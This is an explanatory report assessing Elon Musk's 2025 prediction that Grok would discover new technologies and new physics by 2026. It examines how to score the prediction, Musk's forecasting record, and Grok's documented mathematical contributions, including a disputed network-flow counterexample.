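# Elon Musk's prediction that Grok would discover new technologies and new physics by 2026

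## What Musk predicted and how he linked it to general intelligence

Grok is a family of AI models that most people encounter as a chatbot on the social network X. Elon Musk and eleven AI researchers founded its maker, xAI, in March 2023. According to Quartz, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX later renamed the business SpaceXAI, as it-daily reported in *xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand*. The fourth generation of Grok came out on 9 July 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) called it the most intelligent model in the world.

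Musk and a handful of employees presented Grok 4 in a livestream that Wednesday night. A few minutes in, he predicted that Grok would discover useful new technologies by the end of 2026. He added that it might discover new physics in 2026 and almost certainly would within two years. On 6 December 2026, the technology deadline is 25 days away, and the two-year deadline for physics is in July 2027.

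The stream started more than an hour late, after 9 p.m. Pacific time. It was already Thursday on the American east coast, so TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New 'Superhuman' Grok 4 AI Update* places the launch on Thursday morning. CBS News reported in *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* that Grok 3 had posted antisemitic remarks on X the day before, including praise for Hitler, but nobody on stage mentioned them.

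### The wording

The fullest record of the launch is an automatic transcript, which the podcast service Metacast hosts as *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025). It contains many misheard words, such as "optimists" for Tesla's Optimus robot, so the forecast needs checking against reports by journalists who quoted it directly.

Axios, in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, noted that Musk's praise for Grok 4 grew within minutes from smarter than almost all graduate students, to PhD level in everything, to better than PhD level. Musk then conceded that it might at times lack common sense and had "not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics", though he said that was "just a matter of time". PinkNews, in *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025), also quotes these words. Musk made his forecast immediately afterward, and it contains four claims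 of very different strength.

| What Grok would do | Musk's words | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Discover new technologies in 2025 | "may"; "maybe end of this year" | 31 December 2025 |
| Discover useful new technologies by the end of 2026 | "shocked if it has not done so"; "no later than next year" | 31 December 2026 |
| Discover new physics in 2026 | "might" | 31 December 2026 |
| Discover new physics within two years | "almost certainly" | 9 July 2027 |

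*xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) and Israel Hayom's *Musk makes audacious claim on Grok; crowd silent* confirm the wording, quoting the core of the passage with only trivial differences, such as an "I think" before the first "may". The paraphrases in the press are less reliable. TheWrap reported that Grok would "likely" discover new technologies by the end of 2025, which is more than Musk said and could have led readers to judge him wrong as early as January 1, 2026. Scientific American, in *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, reported the two tentative claims but left out both confident ones, so its readers had no firm prediction to check.

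Musk predicted that the new technologies would be "actually useful" but did not say the same of the new physics. He began by talking about Grok 4, then said what he expected from "Grok". He also told the same audience that the next foundation model would finish training within weeks, so his prediction is most naturally read as covering the whole family of Grok models.

### From exams to experiments

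Musk argued for his forecast in pieces over the quarter of an hour or so after he made it. Israel Hayom complained that he did not explain how a chatbot would make such discoveries. That is fair of the forecast itself, after which a colleague moved straight on to training.

At the launch of Grok 4, xAI emphasized the model's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 experts wrote to be as hard as possible. Scientific American reported that xAI gave Grok 4 a score of 25.4% unaided and 38.6% with tools such as web search and code execution. Grok 4 Heavy, in which several copies of the model work in parallel and compare results, reached 44.4%. Musk guessed that no human could get more than about 5%. He expected models soon to get "every answer right in every exam", after which exams would no longer be informative.

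One of his engineers described the same shortage in training. Grok 4 owed much of its improvement to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. Scoring is easy for a maths problem because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, said the company had used ten times more computing power on this stage than any rival. But the method needs problems that are hard enough to learn from and have a reliable way to tell right from wrong, and fewer of these remain as the model improves.

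Musk's answer was to test an AI's inventions in the real world. "Physics is the law," he said, and everything else is a recommendation. If an AI improved a rocket or a car, or created a new medicine, the test would be whether the rocket reached orbit, the car drove, or the medicine worked. He called this a reinforcement learning loop closed around reality, meaning that the model would learn from whether its inventions succeeded or failed.

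To make such discoveries, Grok would need better tools than the ones it had, which Musk called "primitive". Engineers at Tesla and SpaceX use finite element analysis, which splits a part into many small pieces and computes how the whole will bend or break. They also use computational fluid dynamics, which similarly computes how air or fuel will flow. Musk said Tesla's crash simulations are so accurate that when a physical test gives a different result, the engineers assume something is wrong with the test car. He promised that Grok would get tools of this kind later in 2025.

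A demonstration that night showed that Grok was still far from discovering new physics. Grok 4 had produced an animation of two black holes colliding that ran in an ordinary web browser. The xAI employee presenting it explained that the model had used an approximation that gives wrong results near the centre of a black hole, and had exaggerated the gravitational waves to make them visible. Musk replied that xAI could give Grok the models physicists use.

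The last piece was Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. Musk thought acting in the physical world would make the biggest difference, because Grok could then form a hypothesis and test whether it was true.

This is a sensible enough description of how inventing works, and it is better than pointing to exam scores, but simulators and robots would play quite different roles. A simulator calculates the consequences of laws that people have already programmed into it, so it can help find a better engine but can't reveal an unknown law of nature. To discover one, Grok would need observations from outside the simulator, whether from robots, laboratories or existing data. Musk predicted new technology before new physics, which fits this difference, though he did not give it as his reason.

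The bigger difficulty is speed. At xAI's launch in 2023, Musk had explained his hopes using two Go-playing programs from Google DeepMind. AlphaGo learned from human games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero, which Musk called AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100 to 0. He thought something like this self-play was the path to general intelligence. But a computer can play millions of games of Go and score each one instantly, whereas a rocket launch takes months to prepare and a drug trial takes years. Real-world tests would therefore provide rewards far too slowly for the kind of training that produced Grok 4, unless good simulations replaced nearly all of them. Musk did not say how many real tests the loop would need. By his own account, neither the engineering tools nor the robots were connected to Grok yet, so "shocked" was a strong word to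 use about a deadline less than eighteen months away.

### The thresholds of 2023

During the livestream, Musk never called discovery a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches human ability across intellectual tasks. The term came up when a colleague introduced ARC-AGI-2, an AGI benchmark on which Grok 4 had scored 15.8%. The link between discovery and AGI comes from two statements Musk made in 2023.

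He made the earlier remark on Friday 14 July 2023, in an audio discussion on Twitter that introduced xAI to the public. He said nothing deserves the name AGI "until it's solved at least one fundamental question". He reasoned that humans have solved many, so a computer that cannot solve even one is not as good as humans. He called this "one key threshold" and asked where the solution to the Riemann hypothesis was. (The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in November 2026.) The transcript on Readwise, a reading service, does not label its speakers. But McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, attribute to Musk the joke that directly follows, about xAI's mission being to find out what the hell is really going on.

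*Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023), reporting on the same talk, explained AGI as AI at least as smart as a human. Musk's test is demanding and odd by that definition, because hardly any human has solved a fundamental question. He was comparing AI with what humanity as a whole has achieved. His test also makes such a solution necessary for AGI, but not necessarily sufficient. He guessed that AGI would arrive in 2029, give or take a year. In the same conversation, he complained that the best AI of the day could not write a better novel than a good human, and that it produced "nonsense" when asked how to design a better rocket engine or battery.

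Musk brought up novels and inventions again four months later, when the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him at the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 29 November 2023 (date from Meyer (2023), *Elon Musk admits X is on death row*). Sorkin asked how soon AGI would come, and Musk asked what he meant by it. Musk said that outdoing people who have computers to help them would be a "higher bar", but that if the question was about an AI that could write as good a novel as J.K. Rowling, "or discover new physics, or invent new technology", then "we're less than three years from that point". This wording is from Rev's transcript, *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview*, which breaks off in the middle of the key sentence. A second transcription, in a Tesla Motors Club forum thread titled *AGI is about 3-5 years away says Elon and Huang (NVidia)*, fills the gap with "if you mean", so Musk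 was offering a definition of AGI and then a date for it.

Musk did not say whether an AI would have to be capable of all three feats to meet his definition or just one. A news summary preserved by the archive News Sniffer left out the list and reported that he expected AGI in less than three years. His definition did require the AI to produce something new, whereas Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, described AGI at the same event as software that passes a broad range of tests about as well as a normal person. In 2025, Musk expected tests of that kind to become meaningless.

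The deadline for the 2023 prediction passed a week ago, on 29 November 2026, three years after the interview. That prediction was broader than the one Musk made at the Grok 4 launch in July 2025, because "we" meant the field as a whole. A discovery by any company's AI counts towards the 2023 prediction, but only Grok can fulfil the later one.

### Whether Musk kept to one definition

Musk's own probabilities show that he did not hold the loose reading of his DealBook remark, on which an AI that invents a useful new technology is an AGI. He said he would be shocked if Grok had not done that by the end of 2026, so on that reading he should also have thought xAI very likely to reach AGI by then.

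Yet on 17 September 2025, ten weeks after the launch, Musk posted that he now thought xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5, the next major version, and added, "Never thought that before." TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* said the model was expected by the end of the year. On 18 October, he put the probability that Grok 5 would achieve AGI at "10% and rising", TeslaMagz reported.

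Musk's near-certainty about inventions is consistent with his one-in-ten odds of AGI if AGI requires much more than inventing something. That would fit the minimum he set in July 2023, and perhaps the strict reading of the DealBook list. Alternatively, he may have expected the inventions to come from a later Grok. Neither explanation accounts for another statement that TeslaMagz quotes, that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI", which is hard to reconcile with one-in-ten odds.

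Himanshu Tyagi, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science and co-founder of the AI company Sentient, told TechRadar that Grok 5 should be able to do complex research over the internet, and that people could call this AGI if they liked. But he doubted that Grok 5 would solve new scientific problems any time soon.

Musk has also used other yardsticks. In April 2024, he forecast that AI would be smarter than humans by the following year, Morris (2024) reported in Fortune. He later told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence, a far higher bar, "in around five years", as quoted in Bersin's *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) dates the remark to July 2026. In mid-September 2026, a user on X asked him how close the coming Grok 4.8 was to AGI, according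 to *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Musk replied that it would be Grok 5, which was still unreleased, and did not define AGI.

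## How to score the prediction

Musk gave dates for his forecast but no criteria for judging it, so two people could look at the same result from Grok on 1 January 2027 and disagree about whether he was right. To score the prediction, a judge has to decide what he claimed, what would count as a discovery and how confident he was.

The forecast makes two dated claims about technology and two about physics, and the claims in each pair overlap. A useful technology in 2025 would have settled both technology claims, and new physics this month would settle both physics claims. Merging them distorts the forecast. Buntz summarised it as technologies by the end of 2025 and physics within two years, which leaves out the technology deadline Musk was confident about.

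### Four tests for a discovery

A candidate discovery should count only if it is new, it works or holds up to scrutiny, Grok did the essential part, and it was made in time.

Specialists have to check whether a result is new. Grok learned from an enormous amount of published work, so a result that surprises the user may already appear in an old journal or patent.

The second test can use Musk's own standard for technology, which is that the rocket reaches orbit or the medicine works. In physics, other people must be able to check the derivation or repeat the measurement. An announcement by Musk isn't enough. *xAI props*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, lets traders bet on what xAI will achieve in 2026, and it counts a tweet from Musk as evidence that one product has been released. That is reasonable because xAI decides when to release a product, whereas it can't decide whether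 a drug works.

The hardest test is whether a discovery can be attributed to Grok. At the launch, according to Metacast's transcript, an xAI employee said that a medical research institute was using Grok 4 to search millions of experiment logs and pick out the best hypothesis. If one of those hypotheses led to a medicine, Grok would have picked the hypothesis, but scientists would have chosen the problem, run the experiments and tested the drug.

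Manifold's *Major physics discovery thanks to AI by the end of 2025* has one of the few written rules for crediting AI with a discovery. The rule covers AI in general and requires that, without AI, the breakthrough would conceivably never have occurred "on this timescale". The market's creator added the timescale condition after a trader objected that people might eventually discover almost anything unaided. The creator would also count a case where an algorithm only flagged a few odd objects in the 15 terabytes a telescope records each night, provided those objects led to the refutation of an established theory.

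Crediting software with a discovery for flagging odd objects is too generous a standard for Musk's claim, because it would also credit the telescope. Musk said Grok would discover things, so Grok should supply the central idea, design or proof. People may choose the problem and check the answer.

The last test needs a rule about dates, since confirmation can take years. The fairest rule is to date Grok's result by the day it became public, but wait to score the prediction until others have confirmed or refuted the result. A medicine that Grok designs this month could still make Musk right about 2026, even if it were confirmed much later.

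### Loose and strict readings

Even a candidate that passes all four tests may not be what Musk meant, because "new physics" and "useful new technology" each have a loose, a middle and a strict reading.

| Reading | New physics | Useful new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | A new calculation or proof within known theory | A new design or method that works on paper or in simulation |
| Middle | A new effect that someone predicts and then observes | An invention that someone has built or run and shown to work on a real task |
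| Strict | A confirmed departure from established theory | An invention that people outside the laboratory use because it beats what they had |

The loose reading of physics is easy to satisfy by the standards of 2026. Dubach notes in *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced a proof in theoretical physics that human physicists had not found. A similar proof from Grok would make Musk right on the loose reading but wrong on the other two.

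The Manifold market shows how demanding the strict reading of "new physics" is. Its examples include settling what dark matter is, uniting gravity with the other three forces and finding a magnetic monopole, a particle with only one magnetic pole. A trader asked whether a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance, would count if it worked at room temperature and pressure. The creator answered that it would not, unless making it required learning something that upended the understanding of superconductivity. So Grok could design such a superconductor, and fulfil the technology claim on any reading, without discovering new physics in the strict sense.

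Confirming a discovery under the strict reading is also slow. Quanta Magazine's *The Year in Physics* (2025) describes a "naked" black hole in the early universe, with no galaxy around it, although researchers had thought that galaxies formed first. When the article was written, nobody knew how the black hole had formed or whether it dated from the Big Bang. If Grok had found it, the discovery would arguably satisfy the middle reading, since it would be petty to insist on a prediction first, but it would not satisfy the strict one. A similar discovery made tomorrow could easily still be unexplained in July 2027.

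Musk's remarks at the launch suggest that he meant more than new working software. He conceded that Grok had "not yet invented new technologies", even though in the same stream xAI showed a first-person shooter that a game designer had made with Grok 4 in four hours.

The evidence about what Musk meant by "new physics" is mixed. He told the audience to let the prediction "sink in", which suggests he meant more than another calculation within known theory. Particle physicists also use the term strictly, to mean whatever lies beyond their current theory. But later in the stream, Musk spoke more loosely about whether an AI could "discover new science". The middle reading seems fairest for both the technology and physics predictions, and a judge who prefers another should say so before looking at the candidates.

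### A worked score

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Musk gave no probabilities, so the ones below are the writer's reading of his words.

| Claim | Probability | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology by 31 December 2025 ("may") | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
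| Useful technology by 31 December 2026 ("shocked" if not) | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Physics by 31 December 2026 ("might") | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Physics by 9 July 2027 ("almost certainly") | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Three of the claims come due by the end of this year. If all three fail, Musk's mean score is (0.16 + 0.9025 + 0.16) / 3, or 0.41. If only the claim about useful technology by the end of 2026 succeeds, his mean score is 0.11. Someone who said 0.5 every time would score 0.25 whatever happened. Whether Musk looks well or badly calibrated therefore depends on one disputed judgement about whether some invention was useful enough or Grok's own.

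The exact numbers don't matter much. With 0.2 for "may" and "might", the two results become 0.33 and 0.03, which are still on opposite sides of 0.25.

A good score this year could become a bad one in July 2027. If Grok produces a useful technology this year but no new physics by July 2027, Musk's mean score over all four claims rises to 0.31, which is worse than he would get by always saying 0.5. If both of his confident claims succeed and both tentative ones fail, his mean score is 0.08.

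Four forecasts are too few to measure calibration, which is whether the things someone calls 95% likely happen about 95% of the time. For example, in Metacast's transcript of the launch, Grok 4 Heavy gives the Los Angeles Dodgers a 21.6% chance of winning baseball's World Series. They won, so the forecast gets a poor score of 0.61, but 21.6% was a sensible figure for one team out of thirty in July.

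### Musk's record

Little published scoring covers the Grok forecast, but several people have scored Musk's predictions in general. The largest effort is a New York Times count of his business goals with deadlines. NDTV's *Elon Musk Set 602 Business Goals In 15 Years* reports that the newspaper found 602 such goals in more than 69,000 posts and public comments. Musk met about 19% on time and was late on or never met about 35%. Another 33% were too vague to measure or had no public update, and 13% were not yet due.

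Musk met roughly 35% of his goals on time, excluding those that were vague or still pending. The rate has fallen. Nearly three-quarters of the goals he announced in 2015 succeeded, compared with fewer than half of those set for 2020. FlowingData's *Elon Musk's promise achievement rate over the years* (2026) describes the count as covering X posts and Tesla earnings calls, so it may not include the Grok 4 livestream.

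MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* gives Musk a score of 24%. The site is satirical, but its scoring rule is serious. A prediction gets full marks if it came true on time, half marks if it came true late and none if it failed. Of the site's 94 predictions, 8 had come true on time, 14 had come true late, 5 had partly come true, 46 had failed and 21 were pending. Excluding the pending ones, the score comes to 24% only if predictions that partly came true also get half marks. If only predictions that came true on time count, the score is 11%.

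If Grok invents its first useful technology in March 2027, Musk would get half a mark under MuskOmeter's rule for late predictions, but his 2026 prediction would count as wrong under the Brier score. According to MuskOmeter, when Musk is late, things take on average twice as long as he promised. Doubling his timelines would move the technology deadline to the middle of 2028 and the two-year physics deadline to July 2029.

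This record is only a rough guide, because a company's plan to ship a product differs from a prediction that an AI will discover something. Still, someone who knew nothing else about the technology claim would have done better to start with a probability near 35% than near 95%.

Other reviews mark predictions only as right or wrong. At the end of 2025, Boing Boing's *Mashable reviews Elon Musk’s unfulfilled 2025 promises* listed a man on Mars, widespread robotaxis and AGI among the things that had not arrived. *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), from the small website Intelligibberish, gave Musk 0 out of 10 for an entry built around his estimate that Grok 5 had a 10% chance of reaching AGI, partly because Grok 5 had not come out. But if 10% estimates are accurate, nine in ten of the events they describe will not happen. If Grok 5 never becomes AGI, Musk's estimate will have a Brier score of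 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0.

Prediction markets would suit the Grok forecast better, since traders state probabilities and each market has rules for settling its question. At one point, Manifold traders gave AI of any kind a 6% chance of producing a major physics breakthrough by the end of 2025. That market had written criteria, but its creator admitted that the final decision would be subjective and suggested a poll.

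Questions about Grok tend to concern things that are easier to check. Scientific American reported that, in the week of the launch, Manifold traders gave Grok 4 a 1% chance of debuting on the official leaderboard of Humanity's Last Exam with at least 45% within a month. Struct's *Will any xAI Grok model score at least 50% on the FrontierMath* shows a similar market on a test of very hard mathematics. Its deadline is 30 June 2026, its source is the leaderboard of the research group Epoch AI, and only 13 traders had taken part. Both questions are clear, but they concern exam scores, which Musk had said would soon be meaningless.

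### Television, games and films

Musk's other forecasts that night should show how good his judgement was. Near the end of the stream, he said the first half hour of watchable AI television would "probably" come in 2025. He expected the first really good AI video game in 2026, and "probably" the first watchable AI film that year too.

None of the three predictions has been clearly settled, although the television deadline passed almost a year ago and the other two are 25 days away. Musk did not say who should find the programme watchable, or how much of the writing, editing and acting people could do. Scientific American added to the confusion by reporting that Grok 4 itself would make "playable" games and watchable films by 2026, whereas Musk had spoken of AI in general and of a game that was "really good". The four-hour shooter already met the weaker standard of "playable".

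Musk was more specific about how AI would make games. It would use a commercial game engine such as Unreal or Unity, generate the art, apply it to 3D models and produce a program that runs on a PC, console or phone. He expected this to happen probably in 2025 and "certainly" in 2026. Someone could test that in an afternoon, but the test wouldn't show whether the game was good.

### The bet Musk did not take

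Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who often criticises claims about AI, had tried to get firmer terms from Musk three years before the launch. In 2022, Musk said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against it, as described by Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. To count as AGI, an AI would have to do at least three of these five things:

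- watch films and accurately explain the characters, conflicts and motives
- read novels and reliably answer questions about them
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Vivek Wadhwa, who writes about technology, matched the stake, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. The futurist Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on a website. Musk did not reply.

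Words such as "competent" and "reliably" leave some room for argument, but far less than "useful new technology" does. The conditions also describe abilities, so a doubter can repeat the test with another film or another kitchen. A discovery may happen only once, so judging Grok's share in it depends on the records people kept.

Marcus has since offered Musk two bets of a million dollars. One was on the April 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by around the end of 2025. The other was on Musk's 31 August 2026 post saying that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) says that Musk answered neither offer, and treats the second prediction as the first with a later date. Whether or not that is right, a prediction that has already failed still counts as failed when it is repeated with a new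 date.

Even with fixed conditions, a prediction needs a neutral judge. Marcus also reckons that AI has solved "approximately zero" of the ten challenges he put to the researcher Miles Brundage in 2024, but he is not a neutral judge of them. Suitable terms for Grok would have taken only a few lines in July 2025. They would have required an invention absent from earlier patents and papers, with its central idea first recorded in Grok's output by 31 December 2026, and would have named an independent laboratory to test whether it works.

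## What Grok has discovered since July 2025

Grok has contributed to several new results in mathematics since July 2025, most of them small. The result Musk promoted most was a solution to an old problem about network flows, which he announced in July 2026 and credited to Grok 4.5, but someone using an OpenAI model had already published the solution.

### Eight minutes on an old conjecture

The problem is how to send goods from one source to several destinations over a network of one-way links. In a "fractional flow", the planner may split each shipment over several routes. In an "unsplittable flow", each shipment stays whole and takes a single route, which can overload some links. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved in 1999 that a planner can always turn a split plan into one that keeps shipments whole without increasing the load on any link by more than the size of the largest shipment. Goemans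 then conjectured that this is possible at no greater cost than the split plan.

*Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces the conjecture to January 2000, so it was 26 years old, not 30 as Musk and the press said. It was still a serious problem. *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants* (Swamy, Traub and colleagues, October 2025) called it "famous" and said that extensive work had brought "only limited progress".

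Dmitry Rybin announced a counterexample on 22 July 2026. He had obtained it from GPT-5.6 Pro, according to *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* (2026). His network has seven nodes and nine links and carries three shipments. Each shipment can take a free route or one that charges per unit.

| Shipment | Size | Units on the paid route in the split plan | Price per unit | Cost in the split plan | Cost if the whole shipment pays |
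|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 30 |

The split plan costs 58. The largest shipment is 15 units, so a plan that keeps shipments whole is allowed to add at most 15 units to any link. But the free routes share links and have room for only one whole shipment. If shipments 1 and 2 both took free routes, the first link out of the source would carry 40 units, one over its limit of 39. Each of the other two pairs would also exceed a limit by one unit. At least two shipments must therefore take routes that cost 30 each, so no allowed plan costs less than 60.

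A reader can check the counterexample by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified it in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, in *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture*. They dated their entry the same day as Rybin's announcement.

An X user named Justin Sun wrote that a team had shared Rybin's post in its Slack channel, as 张 reported in *Grok 4.5用8分钟推翻困扰数学界30年的图论猜想，马斯克点赞转发*. Capy, an AI agent running on Grok 4.5 Medium, took up the problem there without being asked and found a new counterexample in eight minutes. Musk then told his followers that Grok 4.5 had just solved the conjecture. The article's headline also credits Grok, although 张 acknowledges in the text that Rybin had used OpenAI's model. The figures of 58 and 60 in the article come from Rybin's post, and 张 gives none for Grok's example.

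So the refutation was not new when Grok produced it. It's also unclear how much of the work Grok did. Rybin's post included the numbers of his counterexample and a link to his chat, so Capy may have had access to the answer. Even if it ignored those details, it started from the fact that the conjecture was false and that a small counterexample existed, which is a big advantage over someone who doesn't know whether to look for a proof or a refutation.

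Ge and colleagues show how much easier the problem became once people understood the first example. They calculated that even on Rybin's network, with a restricted search over costs, only about one part in 1.2 million of the possibilities works. Yet when they gave ChatGPT a theory of why his example works, it built counterexamples from 94 different starting networks. If Capy did not copy, eight minutes is impressive for a cheap setting of Grok 4.5, but Rybin had already shown that the conjecture is false.

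Other reports disagree about which problem Grok solved. Kalak's *Grok 4.5 helps disprove 30-year-old mathematical conjecture* names Graffiti Conjecture 284, a different problem in graph theory. Basenor's *Grok 4.5 Cracks 30-Year-Old Graph Theory Conjecture, Musk Says* (2026), from a shop's blog, describes a question about the "Poisson semigroup" on a sphere, which isn't graph theory. 张's version is the most believable because it follows the posts from Rybin to Sun to Musk. If Grok also settled the question about the sphere, that would be a separate result that needs its own proof and check.

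### Better evidence from mathematics

Paata Ivanisvili, a mathematician at the University of California, Irvine, co-wrote three papers that make a stronger case for Grok. All three identify which ideas came from Grok, and two link to the conversations, so readers can judge how much Grok contributed.

Alpay and Ivanisvili (2025), in *Sharp Lower Bounds for Dyadic Square Functions of indicator functions of sets*, used an idea from Grok 4.20 to replace a weaker one of their own. They took a set of points on the line from 0 to 1 and cut the line into halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Each cut can change how much of the piece around a given point the set covers, as a share of that piece's length. The "square function" at that point is the square root of the sum of the squares of these changes. They wanted to know how small the function's average can be for a set of a given length.

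To answer this, they needed a "Bellman function", a helper function that reduces a problem with endlessly many cuts to one inequality about a single cut. Their first choice gave a bound that was too low. Grok 4.20 suggested another that gives the exact answer. It is built from the time a randomly moving particle takes to leave the interval from 0 to 1. The gain is largest for small sets. When a set covers 1/65,536 of the line, the new bound is about four times the old one, ignoring constant factors.

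As a mathematical result, this meets all four tests for a discovery. Grok supplied the central idea, while people chose the problem and published a proof that others can check. The first version of the paper came out in February 2025, before Grok 4, but Grok's suggestion appears only in a later revision. Grok also identified another function in the paper as the Takagi function, which mathematicians already knew. Alpay and Ivanisvili then moved their own proof about it to an appendix.

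Grok contributed more to *Almost-Orthogonality in Lp Spaces* (Chen, de Dios Pont and colleagues, 2026). The mathematician Carbery had asked how large a sum of functions can get when the functions barely overlap. He gave each pair an overlap score, from 0 if they never overlap to 1 if they are identical. The question was whether a certain upper limit on the sum holds when it uses the square of that score.

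The mathematicians already knew that Carbery's limit fails, because a random computer search had found a counterexample, but that example did not help them see why. Grok Heavy found a counterexample with a simple pattern. Each function equals 1 on a patch of its own and on one patch that all the functions share. With n functions, the sum reaches n on the shared patch, which breaks Carbery's limit when n is large.

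The pattern also shows that, for the repaired limit to hold, the power on the overlap score can be no higher than p/(p − 1), where p is the exponent used to measure the size of the functions. For p = 3, the power has to drop from 2 to 1.5. Grok then proved most of the main lemma used to prove that the repaired limit holds for every whole number p of at least 2.

People still did a lot of the work. They corrected numerical errors in Grok's first counterexample, which was long, and came up with the main idea for the hardest part of the paper, a sharp bound for three functions. Grok 4.20 checked about thirty inequalities for that bound, and Chen and colleagues say they would probably not have attempted such a long proof without Grok. Two of the five co-authors work at xAI, which has an interest in making Grok look good, but the paper lists them as engineering contributors, and anyone can check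 the proofs.

The third paper, Ivanisvili and Xie's *Grokability in five inequalities* (2026), collects smaller results, all of which the two of them checked.

| Problem | Grok version | Best published answer before | Answer with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large the surface of a convex shape can be when a bell curve sets the weights (constant in the lower bound) | 4.20 beta | 0.2865 | 0.3126 |
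| How far two kinds of average can differ for functions of coin flips (range for the best constant) | 4 Expert and 4 Heavy | 1.414 to 2.69 | 1.732 to 2.408 |
| How small a weighted sum of coin flips can be on average when exactly half are heads | 4.30 beta | None found | Exact constant |
| How high the peak must be when a distribution is combined with itself (lower bound) | 4 Heavy | 1.28 | 1.2802 |

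The last row counts as two of the five results because its bound also limits the size of "Sidon sets", which are sets of whole numbers whose members rarely form the same sum in different ways.

Ivanisvili and Xie acknowledge that some of these results are modest. Specialists already knew both numbers in the second row but had not published them. Ivanisvili himself had co-written the earlier paper and knew that its argument gave 2.408. That result fails the novelty test, even though Grok seems to have worked it out without finding it in print.

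Grok's improvement to the peak bound is new but tiny. Earlier researchers had used about 20,000 hours of processor time to reach 1.28. When asked in a single prompt to tighten one of their inequalities, Grok halved a small error term, which raised the bound by 0.0002. It reused their computation.

The surface bound is the best result of the group. It is 9% higher than the previous bound and the first improvement since 2003. Grok kept the construction that Fedor Nazarov used that year, filled in some arguments he had left to the reader and chose better parameter values. This is useful work that a good doctoral student might do, but it falls far short of answering a fundamental question, which is what Musk demanded of an AGI in 2023.

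These papers omit how often Grok fails, which anyone judging the prediction would want to know. Ivanisvili is an expert in this area, so he can pick problems that are likely to be solvable and recognise a good idea among bad ones. A user without his knowledge might get much less from the same model.

### Physics and working technology

None of this mathematics fulfils Musk's predictions, even on the loose readings. The particle in the Bellman function follows Brownian motion, which physicists also study, but the theorem is about sets of points, not nature. The network-flow problem has obvious uses in freight, but the counterexample only shows that a guarantee planners might have hoped for does not exist, which doesn't help anyone route lorries.

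A useful technology would be more likely to come from Musk's other companies. Free Press Journal reported in *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* that the model entered private testing at both companies before its public release. Engineers there could use it on real rockets and cars, but neither having access to Grok nor writing code faster with it would show that Grok had designed anything.

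Musk's plans for engineering were still mostly unrealized in August 2026. On a SpaceX earnings call on August 4, he said the company would train Grok 5 on all the data it had produced in 25 years, hoping to make the world's best AI engineer. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 about the long wait for the model, reports his remarks. SpaceX's records could be very valuable for this, since they presumably include the failed designs and tests that companies rarely publish.

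It is unclear whether Grok ever received the simulation tools Musk had promised for late 2025, or began testing hypotheses with robots. 凤凰网 names two major changes in Grok's development over the past year, the SpaceX data and a rewrite of the underlying software, neither of which is a simulator or a robot laboratory. This is only weak evidence that Grok never received the tools, because xAI could have connected them to Grok for its own engineers without telling the press.

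The same caution applies to the medical research institute that xAI said was using Grok 4 to choose hypotheses when the model launched. Mathematics papers and product news are poor places to look for a new drug, alloy or engine, so not finding one there is only weak evidence that none exists. The technology claim is so far unproven rather than refuted, and a result published by 31 December could still change that.

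### The wait for Grok 5

Any discovery Grok makes by the end of 2026 will probably have to come from a version of Grok 4. Musk launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to 钛媒体's *Grok 4.5和Claude 4.8，在我电脑里“打”起来了*. According to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), he said the public would get access on 9 July. That date was exactly a year after the launch of Grok 4. Basenor reported that Musk conceded two weeks later that Grok 4.5 was "not quite as good as Fable", meaning Claude Fable, the top line of models from the rival company Anthropic.

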